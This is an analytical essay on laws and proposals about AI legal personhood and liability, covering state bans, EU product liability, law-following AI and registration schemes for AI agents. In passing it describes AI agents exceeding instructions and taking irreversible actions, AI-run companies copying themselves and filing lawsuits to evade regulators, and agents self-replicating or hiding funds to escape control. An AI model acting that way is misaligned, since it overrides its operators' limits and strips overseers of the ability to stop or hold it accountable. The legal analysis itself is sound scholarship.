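Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022. The bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots (*Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states with such laws.

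The table gives the operative rules, including two that keep duties on people without mentioning personhood.

| Law or proposal | Operative rule | What it bars |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Rights and duties, on the usual definition of a person |
| North Dakota, 2023 | In state statutes, the word "person" "does not include" AI | Rights and duties that a statute gives to a "person" |
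| Utah, 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Rights and duties, including those that another state confers |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 (proposed) | AI cannot be a person, own property, marry or manage a company | Rights, duties and some powers |
| Kentucky (proposed) | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Probably rights and duties, and one excuse for humans |
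| Delaware, 2026 | A nonhuman entity cannot hold a nurse's or physician's licence | One permission |
| California, 2026 | A defendant cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" | Neither rights nor duties, only a defence |

None of the dangers Nichols listed concerns an AI's duties. The Idaho law probably bars AI duties only because lawyers usually define a legal person as anything with rights or duties. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) does not define "personhood". If Kurki is right that personhood is a bundle, an Idaho court could decide that a single duty, such as keeping a log, doesn't amount to personhood.

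These laws bind courts and officials but not the next legislature. If Idaho's legislators wanted AI agents to owe buyers good parts, they could pass a statute that overrode the old one.

The Ohio and Kentucky proposals are not yet law. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties are trying to pass AI rules before a December deadline but will probably miss it. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September. The half of the Kentucky bill about criminal liability is more useful. A fraudster who uses an agent to send false invoices is already guilty of fraud in most cases, but with a clear rule prosecutors would not have to argue the point.

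Refusing to place duties on AI agents leaves current law unchanged for the buyer of the bad parts. It prevents a penniless agent from being the only debtor, but the buyer would recover more than under current law only if the legislature also required companies to hold capital or insurance.

A refusal can also leave a gap when liability depends on what someone knew. Suppose the agent noticed signs of forgery and shipped the parts anyway, while no human at the supplier saw the certificate. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. If the agent is only a tool, the supplier could argue that nobody there knew anything, and a fraud claim might fail. Delaware's draft addresses this by presuming that the company knows what its agent knows. Idaho could adopt the same presumption, since the rule is about companies.

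### Removing an excuse

California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under this rule, Air Canada could not have used the argument that the tribunal attributed to it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

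The statute doesn't create a new claim, though. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of the bill that state law already held people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The developer of the supplier's model could argue that it could not have foreseen this particular forgery.

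*Law at the Speed of AI* answers that argument. In many legal systems, a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the exact way it happened was not foreseeable. Since published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, a business that deploys one ought to expect harm of that kind. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk the business took on. This seems right for the supplier, which let an agent approve safety-critical parts with nobody watching, but less clearly right for a developer whose customer ignored its warnings.

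Delaware's licensing rule is narrower still. A hospital can use AI to read scans or draft notes, but a licensed human has to answer for the treatment. Legislators can pass such a rule without deciding what AI is, and they can repeat it for any job where a mistake could kill someone. The rule would not help with the sale of machine parts, because nobody needs a licence to sell them.

### From electronic persons to defective products

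The European Union considered giving robots legal status as "electronic persons" but dropped the idea. The European Parliament suggested it in 2017, in a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields published an open letter against the suggestion. They thought it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also looked for an existing legal model for the new status and rejected each candidate:

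- If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would have human rights, such as a right to dignity.
- A company has humans behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot would not.
- A trust would still need a human trustee to manage the robot, so it would not remove the need for a responsible human.

The objection about companies assumes that humans both own and direct them. Under Delaware's draft, a human-owned business stands behind the company, but software manages it. A defender of the letter could reply that the company is then a person because of its owners, and that the software adds nothing to its claim to be one.

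The Commission never proposed the status. An expert group it set up concluded in 2019 that existing persons could bear the liability, and in October 2020 Parliament itself asked for new rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The main European reform to survive is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect, whether or not they were careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court has to consider its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after the sale. A developer will therefore find it hard to escape liability just because an agent learned its harmful behavior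 after it was sold.

Under the directive, a court asks whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, as it would for any other product. The court does not have to decide what the agent itself owed anyone.

In the parts case, however, it protects only some of the victims. Companies can't claim under it, so the buyer couldn't use it to recover the $5 million. A machine operator who loses a hand could sue the manufacturer of the parts, and might also be able to sue the developer of the agent's software if a defect in it let the parts through and the court accepted that this caused the injury. That would put some of the developer's money at risk, which none of the arrangements for the buyer's claim did.

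### A duty on the agent as a standard for its maker

A building code may require a fire door to withstand fire for 30 minutes. Although the rule describes the door, the builder has to install one that meets it and is liable if it doesn't. A duty addressed to an AI agent could work in the same way, with a person responsible for making sure the agent meets it.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more ambitious version in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should design agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry, among other things, about an agent that is completely loyal to a criminal or a corrupt official. An official who orders an illegal search today may need a police officer to carry it out, and some officers will refuse,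 but an agent designed only to obey would not.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers could train agents to follow a much broader set of them. Agents trained this way would have duties without needing any rights.

Applied to the parts case, the scheme could have four steps:

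1. A statute states the duty as it would for a human employee. An agent must not ship safety-critical parts if it has good reason to think the certificate is forged.
2. After an accident, a court compares the agent's logs with that standard. It can do so without deciding whether the agent has a mind.
3. A separate rule determines who pays for the breach. It might be the developer if the supplier used the agent as intended, and the supplier if it had told the agent to accept anything with a stamp.
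4. The developer expects to pay for breaches, so it trains and tests the agent against the standard before selling it.

In the notation for commitments, the third step gives the buyer the commitment C(developer, buyer, the agent breaks the standard in normal use, the developer pays for the loss). The developer, not the agent, is the debtor, and the agent's breach is only the condition that activates the developer's duty.

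Making the developer pay matters most when many businesses share a model. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 suppliers has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss. If the developer could halve that chance by spending $10 million a year, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm. No single supplier would buy the improvement, because it would reduce that supplier's expected harm by only $50,000 a year.

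The legislature would have to decide how strict to make the standard. If the agent misses one forged certificate in 10,000 and every miss counts as a breach, the developer in effect insures all the buyers and will charge suppliers for it. If the developer only has to pass a test in advance, a buyer harmed by a forgery the agent misses gets nothing from the developer.

It is also unclear how well developers could meet the standard. In the experiment with purchasing assistants, an instruction to follow all applicable laws fully restored compliance in only one model. Training may work much better than an instruction, and newer models may do better with either. But a developer facing a strict rule might make its agent so cautious that it rejects good parts.

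Under the usual definition of a legal person, an agent with a legal duty would be one, so O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal might be illegal in Idaho. A drafter could avoid the problem by banning the sale of agents that ship parts with suspicious certificates. The developer's incentives and the buyer's claim would be the same. The only difference would be that no rule addresses the agent itself, which might matter if agents follow laws more reliably when the text is addressed to them. Whether they do would be easy to test.

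### The case against any rights for AI

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argue that AI should have neither the personhood of humans nor that of companies. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Humans are persons because each is a lasting subject of good and bad experiences. Current AI systems probably aren't conscious, and even if they were, a swarm of copies would have the wrong kind of consciousness.
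2. Companies are persons for practical reasons, but over the centuries they have acquired many of the rights of humans. Software that runs a company can use those rights.
3. Rights protect their holder from other people's control. Unlike a ship or a river, AI can argue for more of them.
4. So granting AI almost any rights would lead to further rights, until humans lost control.

Hoel (2026) gives two examples in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*. An AI that runs a company could spend the company's money to influence elections, as companies can now. And if AIs could vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

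Hoel and Aguirre also see a "grounding" paradox in legal personhood for AI. On their premises, a human's rights rest on consciousness and a company's rest on the humans who make it up, so the rights of a company made up only of software would rest on neither. This puzzle is less acute for Delaware's draft, under which every company has an owner, than for a company that nobody owns.

They also have practical objections. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises what they write about "machine corporations", which AI runs without human control. Nobody in such a company can go to prison. Suppose breaking a rule earns $2 million and carries a 10% chance of a $15 million fine. The company gains $500,000 on average by breaking it. A human manager would weigh the same figures plus a 10% chance of prosecution. A $25 million fine would make the breach unprofitable,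 but only if the company had $25 million to lose.

Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of these companies trading in America or Europe while registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations that run on code. In their scenario, when a regulator pursues one company, the others file lawsuits, receive its assets and set up replacements. Markovic notes that state laws against AI personhood would not stop them, because each would be an ordinary company run by software. Ohio's ban on AI managers would come closer to stopping them, though a company could appoint a human to approve whatever the software proposes. A state's refusal to allow such companies also matters less if other places welcome them. In June, for example, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a new category of non-human corporation.

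Hoel and Aguirre therefore propose that a jurisdiction should let a company register or do business there only if a human whom the authorities can identify has real control over it and answers for what it does. They would also register each AI agent under an identifier, like a licence plate, that links it to a human supervisor, and they would ban AI reasoning that people can't read. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to look for a company's intentions in millions or billions of documents, some of them illegible. To keep it fair to deny AI rights, they recommend building AI that is as unlikely as possible to be conscious.

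"Real control" is hard to define. If the supplier's agent sends 2,000 emails a day and a human takes a minute to check each one, checking a day's emails takes about 33 hours, so the human can't approve everything. Control would have to mean setting limits (such as which certificates the agent may accept without asking), watching for warning signs, and being able to stop the agent. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to prevent people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another.

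### Do rights mean losing control?

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) challenge the claim that rights and control are incompatible. They consider the hardest case for their view, a future AI that is a person in the way humans are and has a right to continue existing. They ask what American law would do if that right conflicted with people's right to protection from a catastrophe. Permanent deletion would be legally doubtful, but the law would almost always allow officials to suspend the system and store its weights and state so that they could restart it later. Alexander and Simon neither recommend nor oppose building such an AI.

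Existing law supports their general point. Health officials can quarantine a person with a dangerous infection, and that person keeps nearly all their other rights. The law doesn't always require a hearing before officials act. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food that its inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A regulator could likewise suspend an agent immediately and hear its objections later, which would make the tactic of filing thousands of lawsuits less effective.

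This shows that, at least in law, granting a right doesn't always bring a loss of control. It doesn't show that officials could find and stop every copy of a capable agent, or that AI wouldn't use its first rights to campaign for more. Ships have had a kind of legal personality for centuries without gaining the right to vote, but companies gained rights over time with only humans to argue for them, whereas AI could argue for itself.

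A law that gave an agent only duties, such as checking certificates, and no property, vote or right to sue, would not start the slide that Hoel and Aguirre fear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* separates being open to sanctions from having rights, and so does O'Keefe and colleagues' scheme. Hoel and Aguirre could still object that the agent might become a liability shield, but a statute can hold the people behind it liable whether or not the agent also has a duty.

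### When there is no person to hold responsible

Keeping duties on people is hardest when nobody can find them. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could outlast its owner, or someone could have set it up under a false name. Running an agent without a traceable owner may soon be easier. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. According to the title of that research, they may be able to.

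When an AI agent's owner dies, the agent usually passes by law to the owner's heirs or, if there are none, normally to the state. An executor could switch the agent off, and a victim could claim against the estate. But the executor may not know that the agent exists, and the heirs may have spent the inheritance by the time it causes harm. An agent with an anonymous founder is a harder case, because victims don't know whose estate to look for.

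Suppose such an agent has $40,000, pays $3,000 a month for servers and sells the bad parts that cause a $5 million loss. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would let the buyer sue the agent, as one can sue a ship, and let a court seize its money and "arrest" its software. If the court froze the money on the first day, the buyer could get up to $40,000. If the case took a year and the agent kept paying for servers without earning anything, $4,000 would be left. The court might also need help from the server company or a currency exchange, because the agent might be the only one with the password to its funds.

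*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and colleagues, proposes a system intended to prevent the sale, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It registers each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable contracts and rules govern the agent, and software checks them against current law each time the agent acts. Organisations would deal only with registered agents, and someone could revoke an agent's authority through a "legal kill switch". An agent with no responsible owner could not register, so it would have trouble renting a server or finding a customer.

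A registered AI agent could still lose its owner later. Under ordinary agency law, a human agent's authority normally ends when the person they act for dies. The register could adopt a similar default and suspend the AI agent when its owner dies, or it could require a second responsible party, such as a company, that would survive the owner.

| | Suing the agent | Admitting only registered agents |
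|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Deters the agent only if it wants to keep its money | Blocks the sale if the buyer or the server company checks |
| After the loss | Recovers up to $40,000 | Recovers nothing unless somebody who let the agent in has to pay |
| How an agent could escape | Moves its money or leaves a copy elsewhere | Uses a false identity, or deals with people who don't check |

AULA deals with the larger part of the problem, because preventing a $5 million loss is worth far more than recovering $40,000. But it depends on nearly everyone taking part, and AULA lists participants outside the framework among its limits. An agent running on hacked computers, for example, wouldn't need to rent a server. Excluding unregistered agents would also burden harmless ones, such as a hobbyist's experiment, unless the rules exempted small transactions.

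The two answers can work together: a legislature could require registration and still let victims claim money held by an agent that evaded it. This requires less personhood than Leibo and colleagues suggest. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against sums of money and quantities of bitcoin without treating that property as having obligations. A statute could give private victims a similar claim against an agent's funds. The court would then need a standard for deciding whether the agent's conduct was wrongful. A duty addressed to the agent would be useful here because there may be no human whose conduct the court could judge instead.

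Someone still has to bear the other $4.96 million. One option is to charge the businesses that kept an unregistered agent running. If a server company had to pay for harm done by agents it failed to check, the buyer could collect from someone able to pay, and the company would have a reason to check. But it would pass the cost on to all its customers, and some would take their business to countries without the rule.

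Another option is a fund, paid for by the owners of registered agents, that compensates people harmed by untraceable ones. Britain has a similar scheme for road accidents. The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers, and insurers fund it, so careful motorists contribute through their premiums. If untraceable agents caused $50 million of harm a year and the cost were split equally among 100,000 registered agents, owners would pay $500 per agent each year. Victims could recover their losses without anyone having to decide whether the vanished agent had owed them anything. But the fund would give untraceable agents no reason to take care, and the owners of registered agents would pay for harm they could do little to prevent.
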